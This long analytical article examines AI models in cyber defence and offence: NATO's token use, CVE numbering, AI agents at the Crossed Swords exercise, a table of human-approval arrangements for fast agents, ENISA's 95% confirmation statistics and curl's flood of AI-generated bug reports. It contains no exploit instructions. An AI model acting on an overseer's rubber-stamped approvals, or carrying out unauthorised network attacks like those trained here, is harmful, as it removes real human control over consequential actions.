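Dylan Browne, the NCIA's general manager, said in the statement OpenAI published that AI models for cyber defence were a major advance. According to Сучу, Browne expects them to speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities, identify new threats at machine speed and help defenders stay ahead of adversaries. He also said they would let NATO protect important digital infrastructure faster and on a larger scale.

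The claim about discovery is plausible, since an agent can read in minutes what would take a person days. But how quickly NATO becomes safer also depends on the steps that follow. Suppose the agency takes 10 days to find a flaw and 40 days to patch it, which is within the range of 30 to 60 days that CERT-EU considers usual for patching in large organisations. If a model found the flaw instantly, the whole process would shrink from 50 days to 40. The NCIA has not published how long either stage takes, with or without AI.

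Browne was more cautious about money. He said that wider use would teach the agency about token consumption, patterns of use and the economics of AI models, and that this would help it "optimise costs, evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions", as Zorz quotes him. He spoke of these as future benefits, so the NCIA was apparently still working out what it gets for its tokens, which fits OpenAI's description of NATO's use as "early". His mention of competing solutions also suggests that the agency has not committed itself to OpenAI for the long term, which is relevant to Europe's dependence on American suppliers of cyber AI.

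Price per token is a poor basis for such a comparison. A product that charged $1 per million tokens but needed 20 million to find a genuine flaw would cost $20 per flaw, while one that charged $4 but needed only 3 million would cost $12. Models from different companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens may hold more text for one model than for another. The agency would do better to compare the full cost per repaired flaw, including the hours its staff spend on false alarms.

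The agency could use the method from the air command contracts and run several products on the same copy of a NATO system. If engineers planted flaws in the copy beforehand, the test would also show how many each product missed. The flaws would have to be new, because a model may recognise well-known ones from its training data without much searching.

On 17 November, the day OpenAI published his statement, Browne urged NATO to adopt technology faster so that it would have what it needed before a conflict began. He was speaking at NATO Edge, his agency's conference in İzmir, Türkiye, which opened that day. According to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026), he said that NATO's leaders had agreed to adopt advanced AI models and to build a shared "warfighting cloud" linking command centres with aircraft, ships and submarines. The leaders had already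 approved a plan at their 2025 summit in The Hague to bring new technologies into service sooner, with AI among its nine priority areas.

Browne also said that the NCIA planned to offer €2.7 billion in business opportunities over two years, or about €112 million a month, covering AI, cybersecurity, cloud services, command systems and space. Either token bill in the example above would be less than 2% of that monthly amount, so token costs alone probably would not stop NATO from using the models more or trying several companies' products at once.

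### Why a token count does not measure security

OpenAI wrote that NATO's early use "shows how capable cyber defenders can put frontier models to work". At 300 billion tokens a month, that use went well beyond a few people trying the models out, but a token count doesn't measure whether the work succeeded. An agent that repeats a failed test 500 times uses more tokens than one that finds the flaw on the first attempt. A better model may also need fewer tokens for the same job, so NATO's monthly figure could fall while its security improved.

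If a customer keeps paying for a product, that is some evidence that the product is useful. In NATO's case this evidence is weak, because a single peak in token use doesn't show whether use continued at that level, and the price is unknown. The tenfold rise in cyberdefence spending that DiMolfetta and Konkel reported shows that NATO takes the threat seriously, but spending, like token use, measures what goes into defence rather than how well it works.

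NATO could most usefully publish the number of serious vulnerabilities it confirmed and fixed with the models' help, alongside the number its older tools and staff found in the same systems. Without that comparison, a large number might only mean that the software was in poor condition. The share of reported vulnerabilities that NATO confirmed would show how much of its engineers' time went on false alarms. The time from first report to installed patch would test Browne's claim about speed. The number of patches that engineers had to withdraw would show whether the agency had rushed.

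None of these figures would show the flaws the agents missed. To find those, NATO could hire professional testers to break into the same systems before and after the agents work on them. If the testers needed three days the first time and three weeks the second, the systems would have become harder to attack, provided the testers were equally skilled both times and NATO had changed little else in between.

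NATO has good reason to keep its unpatched flaws secret, and perhaps also which systems it has searched. It has much less reason to withhold totals for flaws it has already repaired. An attacker would learn very little from a statement that, for example, the NCIA had repaired 60 serious flaws in six months, usually taking nine days each. ENISA and CERT-EU published such totals for their review of 27 software projects.

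### The NCIA's authority to number vulnerabilities

ENISA announced on 6 August 2026 that the NCIA had become a numbering authority for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability has one record, with an identifier made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The identifiers prevent a common confusion in which two security teams describe the same flaw in different words and assume they are discussing different flaws.

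The NCIA says the NATO Cyber Security Centre can now assign these identifiers to eligible vulnerabilities "within the NATO enterprise". For example, if the centre finds a flaw in a booking program that NATO wrote and shares with several defence ministries, it can reserve an identifier the same day instead of requesting one from another organisation and waiting. It can use the identifier in private messages to the ministries while engineers write a patch, and publish the record once the patch is ready. Each ministry can then look up the identifier to see whether it runs the affected version.

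A flaw in a commercial router on NATO's network would normally get its identifier from the router's manufacturer or another authority responsible for that product, rather than from NATO. Assigning an identifier also does not repair the flaw. According to CyberScoop's *NATO and an AI startup can now name and track software vulnerabilities*, AISLE, the AI security company that joined at the same time, has narrower authority and may number only flaws in its own products. It reports flaws it finds in other programs, such as Linux, through the authorities for those projects.

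ENISA oversees the NCIA in this role. It has been a "root" of the programme since November 2025, so it recruits, trains and supports numbering authorities and helps ensure they follow the rules. By August it had 20 of them. It had recruited 12 itself, and the other 8 had moved from MITRE, the American nonprofit that has long handled the programme's daily work. The American government's cyber agency, CISA, runs the programme as a whole. In April 2025 the catalogue nearly shut down before a last-minute contract extension saved it, according to CyberScoop. Having 20 authorities under a European root would make it easier for Europe to carry on if the catalogue were threatened again, but they still depend on that shared catalogue.

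The NCIA's notice doesn't mention AI, but Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity and operations officer, said the effect of frontier models on finding and exploiting flaws had made strong systems for managing those flaws more necessary. If agents find many more flaws, waiting for another organisation to number each one becomes a real delay, which the NCIA can now avoid for NATO's own software.

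The agency's CVE records could eventually provide some public evidence of what it finds, but they would be a poor measure of OpenAI's contribution. A record need not include which tool found the flaw, and the catalogue leaves out anything NATO decides not to disclose. The NCIA may also publish more records simply because it can now issue them itself.

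## AI agents at the Crossed Swords exercise

There is no published example from the NCIA, so one of the few public accounts of how operators from NATO countries use OpenAI's models comes from Crossed Swords 2026, a military exercise held in Tallinn, Estonia, from 2 to 6 November. The CCDCOE organised it for more than 250 participants from over 40 countries (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*).

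The participants came from NATO members and partner states and included cyber operators, digital forensics specialists and special operations units, according to Peter Suciu. The Russian translation of his English text also mentions "liquidators of threats". Suciu probably wrote "threat hunters", who search networks for undetected intruders.

### What the exercise trains

Much of Crossed Swords is about attack, although the CCDCOE calls it a cyber defence exercise. Dall and Hladky, who directed the 2025 edition, explain in *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025) that the exercise trains military commanders to manage offensive and defensive operations, and technical specialists to carry them out. In 2025 it had two cyber headquarters and about 240 participants. Legal advisers, special forces and information specialists worked alongside the cyber units. Some of the attacking units were under military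 command, and others played volunteers.

The organisers have gradually tied the cyber operations to physical ones. The exercise first included a "cyber-kinetic" engagement, which combines hacking with physical force, in 2017, according to Defense Daily's *European Cyber Center Conducts Exercise With First Cyber-Kinetic Engagement* (2017). *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (Cowan, 2019) reported that the exercise added ground robots and a cyber command element two years later. It then had just over 100 participants from 21 countries, less than half its present size.

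Combining cyber and ground operations is mostly a matter of timing and judgement. Suppose soldiers have to recover stolen equipment from a warehouse while a cyber unit keeps the cameras off. If the cameras came back two minutes too soon, the operation could still fail even if the cyber unit had done everything right. The commander therefore has to know how long the soldiers need and what they will do if the cameras come back early. A legal adviser has to check whether the same system also serves the clinic next door.

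Locked Shields, the CCDCOE's other large exercise, is much bigger than Crossed Swords and mainly defensive. Its 2026 edition brought together more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, according to NATO CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). They tried to keep essential services running during simulated attacks on infrastructure and military systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The security company mnemonic, which took part in Crossed Swords in 2025, describes it as mainly offensive, with some defence and information work. In 2019, at least, Crossed Swords trained the specialists who would play the attackers at Locked Shields.

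### From planning help in 2025 to agents in 2026

The CCDCOE had already tried AI on a small scale at Crossed Swords the year before. Dall and Hladky describe running openly available language models on the organisers' server, which had limited computing power. The models could draw on the exercise scenario, briefings on the countries in it, and NATO's planning manual and cyberspace operations doctrine. For each question, software looked up the relevant passages and passed them to the model, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Participants planned first without AI and then with it.

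Dall and Hladky reported that AI produced results in seconds that would have taken several hours to compile. They warned that users needed expertise to ask good questions and to notice errors and gaps in the answers. Someone still had to check the results, so AI saved less time than the difference between hours and seconds. The order of the trial also favoured AI, because participants had already worked through the scenario once when they began using it. Having half the teams start with AI would have separated its effect from the effect of practice.

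The 2026 exercise went considerably further by using agents, which can act on a network, whereas a planning assistant only answers questions. Participants built agents for cyber operations with Daybreak, which was appearing at the exercise for the first time, then deployed and evaluated them. According to one source, they worked in a "local environment".

That phrase could mean that the models ran on the CCDCOE's own machines, as they did in 2025. More likely, only the agents and the practice systems ran there, and the agents called OpenAI's models over the internet, as customers normally do. In that case, much of what the agents read would have gone to OpenAI. This matters little for an invented scenario, but a military unit would have to consider carefully whether to send a company the details of a real operation.

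It is also unclear which models the participants had. GPT-6 Cyber came out during the exercise and the newest Daybreak tools just after it, so the participants used older models and tools unless the CCDCOE had early access. If they did use older ones, any results would understate what the same people could do with Daybreak a few weeks later.

### Building, deploying and evaluating an agent

The reports by Zorz, Fox and Lion and Сучу do not explain what tasks the agents had, which decisions needed a person's approval or how performance was judged. They also give no results, so readers cannot tell from them whether the agents worked well or helped at all.

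In a made-up example of what the work could have involved, a team has to protect a port's simulated network. To build an agent, the team chooses a model and writes instructions, such as to look for staff accounts that sign in from two distant places within an hour. It connects the agent to a tool for searching the network's logs, the automatic records of who did what and when. The team also decides what the agent may change, because an agent that can only read logs can waste people's time, but one that can lock accounts could stop the port from working.

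The team deploys the agent by running it while other participants attack the network. The team may then discover that it gave the agent poor instructions. For example, an agent that hasn't been told about satellite connections will mistake ships' officers for intruders and raise an alarm each time they sign in from the port and then by satellite.

An AI agent is easier to evaluate in an exercise than on a real network, because the organisers can record every attack. Suppose there were ten intrusions and the agent raised 25 alarms, eight of which each identified a different intrusion. The agent found 80% of the intrusions, but only 32% of its alarms were right. A team without an agent might find six intrusions and raise seven alarms. Whether the agent is better depends on how long people need to dismiss its 17 false alarms and how much harm the two extra intrusions it found would have done.

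Even this comparison would be weak evidence. A difference between eight out of ten and six out of ten could easily be luck, and one team may have had better analysts. The organisers would need several teams of similar skill to face the same attacks, which is difficult to arrange with 250 people in five days. Crossed Swords is therefore better for finding out how agents fail than for measuring how much they help.

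### A programme for defenders in an exercise about attack

*NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, an article on the trade site SecurityWeek, said the CCDCOE was integrating agents and Daybreak into "offensive cyber operations training" (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI, however, presents Daybreak as a programme for defenders.

Neither description makes clear what the agents did. According to Сучу, participants worked on both offensive and defensive tasks, and the press reports on OpenAI's announcement mention only agents for "cyber operations". Dall and Hladky use "cyber warfare missions" to cover offence, defence and exploitation (in military usage, exploitation generally means gathering intelligence from other people's systems). Crossed Swords is mainly about offence, so some of the agents probably worked on attacks against practice systems, though all of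 them may have been defensive.

The organisers openly train people to attack. When the 2025 exercise opened, the CCDCOE's director, Tõnis Saar, said that cyberspace called for "a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities", according to Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025). OpenAI emphasises defence. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said that Daybreak would help NATO's defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers used them. That describes the NCIA's work well, but it leaves out the offensive skills that make up much of the training at Crossed Swords.

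Teaching people to attack networks helps defenders. Locked Shields would be a poor test if nobody could attack its networks competently, and a defender who has planned an intrusion knows which traces it leaves and which alarms to check first. Likewise, a team that has never seen an AI agent attack a network will be guessing when it designs defences against one. The need is urgent. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that general models such as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra can already beat the UK's hardest hacking test.

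Crossed Swords also prepares people for real military operations, so the defensive argument covers only part of the exercise. A company hires professional testers to find weaknesses it can repair, but a commander who coordinates a cyber unit with special forces is practising how to act against an opponent. Defenders can learn how intruders behave without that training. Saar's case for offensive capabilities covers the rest of the exercise, but it is a case for military strength, not for repairing software. Calling the whole exercise defensive is also unlikely to reassure an opponent. Russian state media used the words "exercises at Russia's borders" in the headline of its translation of Suciu's article.

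Daybreak's rules would allow attacks at the exercise but apparently not in a war, because users need permission for the machines they attack. The CCDCOE can give that permission for every machine on its practice network, but an enemy would not. An agent that followed the rules in Tallinn would break them if someone used it against a foreign ministry, even with the same code and instructions.

OpenAI can agree to other terms, however. Its contract with the Pentagon permits use "for all lawful purposes", according to the extract that OpenAI published. Under a clause like that, an operation must be legal but does not need the consent of the target's owner. OpenAI said that the models it was giving the Pentagon had safeguards, and that it would be able to verify independently that its red lines were not crossed. But Sam Altman also said that OpenAI should not judge whether the Pentagon's decisions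 about using AI were good or bad, Techzine reported. The terms for Crossed Swords are unpublished, and the Pentagon contract is not evidence that NATO has similar ones.

Rules on using the models also cannot control what people learn from them. An officer who spends five days building agents in Tallinn can go home and build similar ones with an open-weight model, or with whatever their own government supplies. This is the strongest form of the worry about military use, because neither monitoring by OpenAI nor a stricter contract would prevent it.

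One exercise in Tallinn changes little for the United States, which already has its own military AI programmes. A task force of the US Army's cyber command had "mapped out" an entire defensive team of agents, including network analysts, by October, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). US Cyber Command was discussing the use of AI in attack even earlier, Axios reported in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The exercise probably matters more to smaller countries that have no such programme.

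Some analysts want companies and governments to cooperate openly on such operations. *AI-Cyber Operations* (Bearman, 2026) argues that the United States could lead in them only if government and industry created appropriate safeguards. OpenAI could also be more open about Crossed Swords by saying whether Daybreak agents took part in offensive tasks, and on what terms, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Until it does, the word "defensive" fairly describes Daybreak's stated purpose but only partly describes how its customers train with it.

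### Human control when agents are faster than people

Zorz, Fox and Lion, and Сучу all mention an emphasis on human control, but none explains what that control involved. Baker, a former acting under secretary at the Pentagon, had called in April for "appropriate human judgment" in defence operations. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reported her view that keeping final decisions with people would take a "workforce transformation". She was right to treat human control as a workforce question.

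An agent guarding a simulated hospital might notice one night that the server that delivers laboratory results to the wards has started sending a large amount of data to an unfamiliar address. An intruder may be stealing patient records, or the hospital may have just started using a new backup service. Disconnecting the server would stop a theft, but doctors would also lose access to their patients' blood test results.

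The agent has read 40,000 lines of logs in about a minute. At two seconds a line, the officer on duty would need 22 hours to read them. The officer therefore cannot fully check the agent's work and can only judge a summary. How much control the officer keeps depends on when the agent has to stop and ask.

| Arrangement | What happens | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The officer approves every step | The agent makes 200 log searches; at 30 seconds for each approval, 100 minutes pass before it can recommend anything | A thief would have time to copy most of the records |
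| The officer approves only the disconnection | The agent searches freely, recommends disconnecting the server and waits about five minutes for an answer | Some records may leave during the wait |
| The officer can reverse what the agent does | The agent disconnects the server at once | The wards lose their results until the officer steps in, even if the alarm was false |
| The officer sets limits beforehand | The agent blocks the unfamiliar address for 15 minutes and asks before doing more | A genuine backup is delayed |

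Limits set beforehand work best here, because the first action is quick, narrow and easy to undo. The officer then has 15 minutes to make the decision that could hurt patients. The limits only help if someone has listed in advance the servers that no agent may disconnect on its own. The CCDCOE has been working on something similar for protected organisations. Dall and Hladky explain that its exercises have included a digital version of the Red Cross emblem, which marks a system as protected. An agent could check for that mark before acting.

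The officer also needs information from a source other than the agent. A good summary would include the evidence for a theft, the services that would stop and how to restore them, but it would leave out the new backup if the agent had no access to the maintenance calendar. A two-minute phone call to the hospital's night technician could settle the matter. A second AI model could check the summary against the logs as fast as the agent wrote it, but it would make the same mistake without access to the calendar.

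The number of decisions matters at least as much as the quality of each one. If agents on several networks send 60 such requests an hour and each takes five minutes to check, the centre needs five officers who do nothing else. A single officer would have one minute per request and would soon be approving most of them unread. The records would still show that a human had approved every action, as the rules require.

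Commanders may also accept less control once a conflict starts. Breaking Defense reported on a US Army tabletop exercise, set during a crisis in 2027, in which an imaginary enemy used AI to launch attacks that arguably adapted too fast for people to keep up. Someone commented afterwards that there might be "a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in peacetime. A commander under such pressure could reasonably let an agent disconnect servers without asking. It would be much better to decide in peacetime which servers an agent may disconnect than to leave that decision to a tired officer during an attack.

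US Cyber Command is testing several levels of oversight and has ruled out fully autonomous deployment, according to Axios. That still allows every arrangement in the table above, since each keeps a person involved. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI says the system will not take over high-stakes decisions that require human approval, but it leaves existing law and policy to determine which decisions those are. If a policy changed to allow an agent to act alone, that clause would no longer prevent it.

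Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's cyber institute argue in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that agents are changing cyber operations faster than armed forces are developing ways to deploy them responsibly. They call this gap a "control deficit". In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) see a gap in Europe too and recommend that the EU develop a strategy for monitoring autonomous agents in real time.

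Crossed Swords would be a good place to measure how well human control works, because mistakes there hurt nobody. The organisers could mix five wrong recommendations, such as disconnecting the hospital's server during a genuine backup, with 35 sound ones and count how many of the wrong ones the officers refused, then repeat the test with twice as many recommendations an hour. If the officers refused four of the five at the slower pace and only one at the faster, the CCDCOE would have a rough idea of how many agents one person can supervise.

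## The EU review in which maintainers confirmed 95% of assessed flaws

Two EU bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, used frontier models from several companies to look for flaws in 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential flaws they assessed. Unlike Crossed Swords, this review has public results. The agencies described it in a joint report in November 2026. The figures in the press come from a summary of that report in OpenAI's announcement about NATO. None of the press accounts mentions a role for NATO in the review.

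The result is good evidence that AI models combined with human expertise can produce reports that are nearly always worth a maintainer's time. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's own models, and no evidence about how many flaws the review missed.

### How the agencies ran the review

EconoTimes reported that the tools included OpenAI models available through Daybreak and the Codex security plug-in. The press accounts do not name the other companies' models. According to Gouin-Peyrot, ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so both are plausible candidates. The system of agents that CERT-EU described in April is a less likely candidate because it imitates a break-in test, which is a different job from reading a project's code.

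The only evidence that the agencies tested source code and not live applications is Fox and Lion's second-hand report. Neither EconoTimes nor Zorz mentions this. The claim is probably right, because the Codex plug-in works on source code and a "software project" with maintainers is usually code rather than a running service. The agencies may still have run some of the code, since the plug-in can test a suspected flaw in isolation.

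If the review covered only source code, it would have missed mistakes in how EU institutions run their software. For example, if an administrator never changed the default password on a document archive, anyone who looked it up in the manual could read the archive, even if its code had no flaws. A maintainer may also confirm a flaw in a feature that every EU institution has switched off, and that flaw would count towards the 95% even though it endangered none of them.

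The press accounts do not explain how the agencies chose the 27 projects, and the choice could easily have affected the result. Experts have searched some widely used programs for twenty years and few obvious flaws remain, so a larger share of a model's findings there is likely to be wrong. Maintainers could confirm a much larger share of the same model's findings in a neglected program with dozens of obvious flaws. The agencies may also have preferred projects whose maintainers had time to answer.

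An EU action plan may explain why the agencies did this work. According to a summary by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, the plan includes a pilot campaign to patch critical open-source software faster, partly with AI, which ENISA was to launch in the last quarter of 2026. The timing fits, but no account links the pilot to the 27 projects.

The press accounts also omit how many potential flaws the models flagged, who filtered them before maintainers saw them, how severe the confirmed flaws were and how many have been patched. The joint report may include some of this information. Maintainers confirmed 84 flaws in 27 projects, or about three per project, which seems low given that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox alone. The comparison is rough because Firefox is far larger than most programs, but it suggests that the agencies searched lightly, that they passed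 on only the findings they trusted most, or that maintainers had not yet assessed all the findings.

### Eighty-four out of 88

The reported 95% rate implies that maintainers confirmed 84 of the 88 potential flaws they assessed and rejected four. No other whole number fits, since 83 would round to 94% and 85 to 97%.

Maintainers are good judges of whether a reported flaw is real because they know the code, have no obvious interest in making an AI company look good, and usually take on more work when they confirm a flaw. They can still be wrong. A busy maintainer may accept a doubtful report because adding a harmless check is quicker than arguing, while another may reject a genuine flaw as intended behavior. The first error lowers the count of false alarms and the second raises it. With only four rejections, if two were mistaken, the true number of false alarms would be half the reported number.

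For the 88 assessed flaws themselves, 84 is simply the count. Uncertainty comes in when someone uses the result to predict how often similar reports on similar software would be right. A common way to express it is a 95% confidence interval, whose 95% has nothing to do with the confirmation rate. The textbook formula for a proportion gives 91% to 99.8%, but it works badly when nearly all the results are the same. Wilson's formula is more reliable in such cases:

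(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 84/88, n is 88 and z is 1.96, the standard value for a 95% interval. The result is about 89% to 98%. If the long-run rate were 89%, a review of this size would confirm 84 or more reports about 3% of the time, so a rate that low is possible but unlikely. The range corresponds to between 2 and 11 false alarms in every 100 reports, and most projects could tolerate even 11.

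The calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, which is doubtful when 88 reports come from at most 27 projects. If one project had forgotten the same permission check on 40 web pages, and the models had reported each page separately, a maintainer who accepted the first report would accept all 40. The review would then contain 49 separate judgements rather than 88, and 45 of them would be confirmations. The rate would fall to 92%, with an interval from 81% to 97%. The rejections could also all come from one source, such as a maintainer with an unusually narrow idea of what counts as a flaw, in which case the rate everywhere else would be 100%.

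The interval is also too narrow to apply to other software, because it accounts only for random variation. If the agencies chose easy projects, the confirmation rate on hard ones could lie well outside it.

### Why the rate is not OpenAI's

OpenAI gave no separate confirmation rate for its own models, and the combined figure isn't enough to calculate one. For example, if its models had produced 20 of the 88 assessed reports, their rate could have ranged from 80%, if all four rejected reports were theirs, to 100%, if none were.

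Publishing a separate rate for each model would help only a little, because each rate would be based on few reports. By the same formula, a model with 20 confirmed reports out of 20 could still have a long-run rate as low as 84%. The agencies may also have given different projects to different models, so one model might look worse only because its programs were older and had been searched more thoroughly before. For a fair comparison, every model would need to search the same projects, and the maintainers would need to review the reports without knowing which model wrote each one.

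OpenAI said the results showed the value of combining AI tools with human expertise, according to EconoTimes. The results are consistent with that view, but to establish it, the agencies would also have had to send maintainers some reports that no person had checked and compare the confirmation rates. OpenAI's comment suggests that people played a substantial part in the review. If so, the 95% reflects the work of models and experts together, and a ministry that bought the same models without the experts should expect a lower rate.

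### What the choice of denominator can hide

A confirmation rate depends on which reports are included in the total. In a hypothetical review with the same 84 out of 88 confirmed, the models flag 300 suspected flaws. Agency staff discard 180 and send the other 120 to maintainers, who have assessed 88 by the time the agencies write their report. Of the 84 that the maintainers confirm, 50 are vulnerabilities and 34 are ordinary bugs that no attacker could use.

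| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine flaws among assessed reports | 84 of 88 | 95% |
| Genuine flaws so far among reports sent | 84 of 120 | 70% |
| Genuine flaws so far among everything the models raised | 84 of 300 | 28% |
| Vulnerabilities among assessed reports | 50 of 88 | 57% |
| Vulnerabilities so far among everything the models raised | 50 of 300 | 17% |

All five rates are correct, and they are useful to different people. A maintainer deciding whether to read the agencies' reports needs the 95%. An agency planning its staffing needs to know that its own people had to check 300 suspicions. At two hours each, they would spend 600 hours so that maintainers wasted time on only four reports. That division of work is reasonable, because the agency chose to run the search and the maintainers did not. But someone who saw only the 95% would badly underestimate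 how much work the search took.

Nobody has assessed 32 of the reports. If all of them are genuine, the rate among the reports sent would be 97%, and if all are wrong, it would stay at 70%. They are probably a little worse than the assessed ones, because maintainers can deal quickly with a clear report that includes a working test and tend to leave vague ones for later.

In OpenAI's wording, as the press relayed it, the 88 are the potential flaws that maintainers "assessed", which leaves open how many others were waiting. A backlog would not be surprising, since ENISA (2026) heard in the consultations for its July paper that open source needed a strategy to keep vulnerability reports from overloading maintainers. *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026) reported that by October some maintainers had stopped accepting AI-generated reports altogether. In Help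 Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), curl's lead developer points out that accurate reports also add to the load.

The difference between a bug and a vulnerability could matter as much. Zorz writes that maintainers confirmed 95% of the potential issues "as real", and EconoTimes reports that they confirmed them as genuine. Neither phrase means that an attacker could use the flaw. For example, a program might crash whenever its settings file contains a negative number. The bug is real and its maintainer would probably fix it, but only an administrator can edit that file, and an administrator can already switch the program off.

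According to HeroDevs, a company that supports outdated software, only 15–16% of reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, turn out to be vulnerabilities, and a growing share are real bugs with no security risk. That figure is not directly comparable with the EU's 95%, because curl takes reports from anyone and counts only vulnerabilities as successes, while the EU figure covers reports from two expert agencies and may count any real bug. In the invented review, the comparable rate could be from 17% to 57%, depending on whether curl's reporters discard weak findings before sending them.

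### The flaws that the review missed

Even a perfect confirmation rate would not show that software is safe. The rate measures precision, the share of reports that are correct, rather than recall, the share of existing flaws that a search finds. The 84 confirmed flaws would be 84% of the total if the 27 projects contained 100 flaws, but 21% if they contained 400. The confirmation rate would be 95% in both cases.

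Higher precision often means lower recall. A tool that reports only one obvious flaw can have a perfect confirmation rate and still be almost useless. Suppose that 30 of the 180 suspicions discarded in the invented review were genuine. The strict filter would have spared the maintainers 150 false alarms but left in place 30 real flaws that a model had already flagged. An agency that cares most about preventing break-ins should probably filter less strictly for software that many institutions depend on, and accept a lower confirmation rate.

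Some claims about AI and security depend on recall even when the available evidence is about precision. Hans de Vries of ENISA said in May that companies no longer had an excuse for not knowing about a vulnerability in their products, because "you can actually, right now, see it and fix it", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*. That is fair to companies that never searched their code, but too harsh on those that searched carefully and missed something, unless the tools find nearly everything. The EU review can't show whether the tools do, because nobody knows how many flaws the 27 projects contained.

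The agencies could roughly estimate how many flaws the models missed, using data they may already have. Biologists estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Two models that search the same code can serve as the two catches. Suppose one model found 60 of the 84 confirmed flaws, another found 48, and 24 of these were the same. The second model found 24 of the first model's 60, or 40%. If it finds 40% of flaws in general, its 48 are 40% of a total of 120. Together, the two models would have found 70% of the flaws and missed about 36.

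The real number missed would probably be higher. The method assumes that flaws that are easy for one model to find are no easier than others for the second, which is unlikely when companies train their models on much of the same public code. Both models will tend to find the same obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones, and this large overlap makes the estimated total too low. An estimate of 120 is therefore better read as a minimum.

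The same overlap makes a partial search more valuable to defenders than its recall alone would indicate. Attackers with similar models will also find the obvious flaws first, so patching those removes the flaws attackers are most likely to use. In the example, if defenders had searched only with the second model, an attacker with the first would still find 36 unpatched flaws. If they had used both models, that attacker would find none with the same effort. ENISA and CERT-EU therefore had a good reason to use several companies' models, even though this made the headline figure harder to interpret.

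The review may have missed some flaws, because models give different results from one run to the next. An attacker who spends ten times as much searching a single program may well find flaws the agencies missed when searching 27.

### The four flaws that ENISA found with OpenAI's models

OpenAI also described a smaller result that concerns only its own models. ENISA used them to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. The press accounts don't name the software or give the severity of the flaws. They also don't indicate whether the four came from the review of 27 projects, so it's unclear whether the 84 includes them.

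The four vulnerabilities with published fixes can't be used to calculate a confirmation rate, because they include only successes. ENISA may have examined five suspected flaws to find these four, or 500. The result does show that the work led to repairs, which OpenAI has not shown for NATO. A fix is also fairly strong evidence that a flaw was real, since a developer had to understand the problem well enough to change the code.

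How much the fixes matter depends on how severe the flaws were. OpenAI's description of vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions could fit a flaw that let anyone on the internet run commands on a server holding confidential drafts of EU laws, or one that let a staff member see the title of a colleague's private meeting. Flaws in shared software matter more because an attacker who learns to exploit one can try it on every institution that runs the program. A single patch can likewise protect all of them.

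If the developers followed the usual practice, the four flaws may already have public CVE records, often with a severity score from 0 to 10. But an outsider might read all four records without realising that ENISA was involved. If ENISA or OpenAI listed the four identifiers, anyone could look up how serious the flaws were, and the developers could confirm who had reported them.

ENISA may have a good reason to wait, because some institutions may not have installed the fixes yet. If 60 institutions used one of the programs and 20 had not installed the patch, attackers would learn which program to target from a public statement that the EU depends on it. Until those 20 install the patch, ENISA could publish the four severity scores and the number of days each repair took without naming the software.

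## From report to repair at curl, GitHub and the UK government

The open-source project curl, a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, and a series of hackathons inside the UK government give more detail than the EU review about what happens after AI reports a flaw. In all three, which are separate from OpenAI's announcement, AI models reported flaws faster than people could check and fix them.

### False reports, then accurate ones, at curl

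The data-transfer program curl has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how its security team handled reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The team had seven experienced maintainers and usually answered a report within an hour. Several of them then worked out whether it described a vulnerability, which took from hours to several days. If it did, they agreed with the reporter on the vulnerability's severity and wrote a first patch. At that time, the team received three or four reports a week.

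curl used to pay for these reports, from $500 for a minor flaw to as much as $10,000 for a critical one. Language models made it easy to try for the money without understanding the code. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows an example in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash never happened. About one report in six had once turned out to be a real security flaw, but by early 2026 it was more like one in 20 or 30, according to the news site LWN. curl stopped paying on 1 February and left HackerOne, the platform on which it received reports. GitHub and email worked less well than the team had hoped, Help Net Security reports, so a month later it returned to HackerOne, without the payments.

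The reports that followed were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that false reports were no longer a problem and that the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities, at 15–16%, was back to about its level before AI. But reports were arriving at about double the rate of 2025. In May they averaged more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). By late October there were about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who were guessing for money, but the models also improved sharply in the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the better reports.

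Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but if the bug is real, the team has to work out whether an attacker could use it. In his October slides, Stenberg put the assessment at "hours to days per issue", without separating vulnerabilities, bugs and false reports. He added that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. At ten reports a day and four hours each, assessment alone would occupy five people full time.

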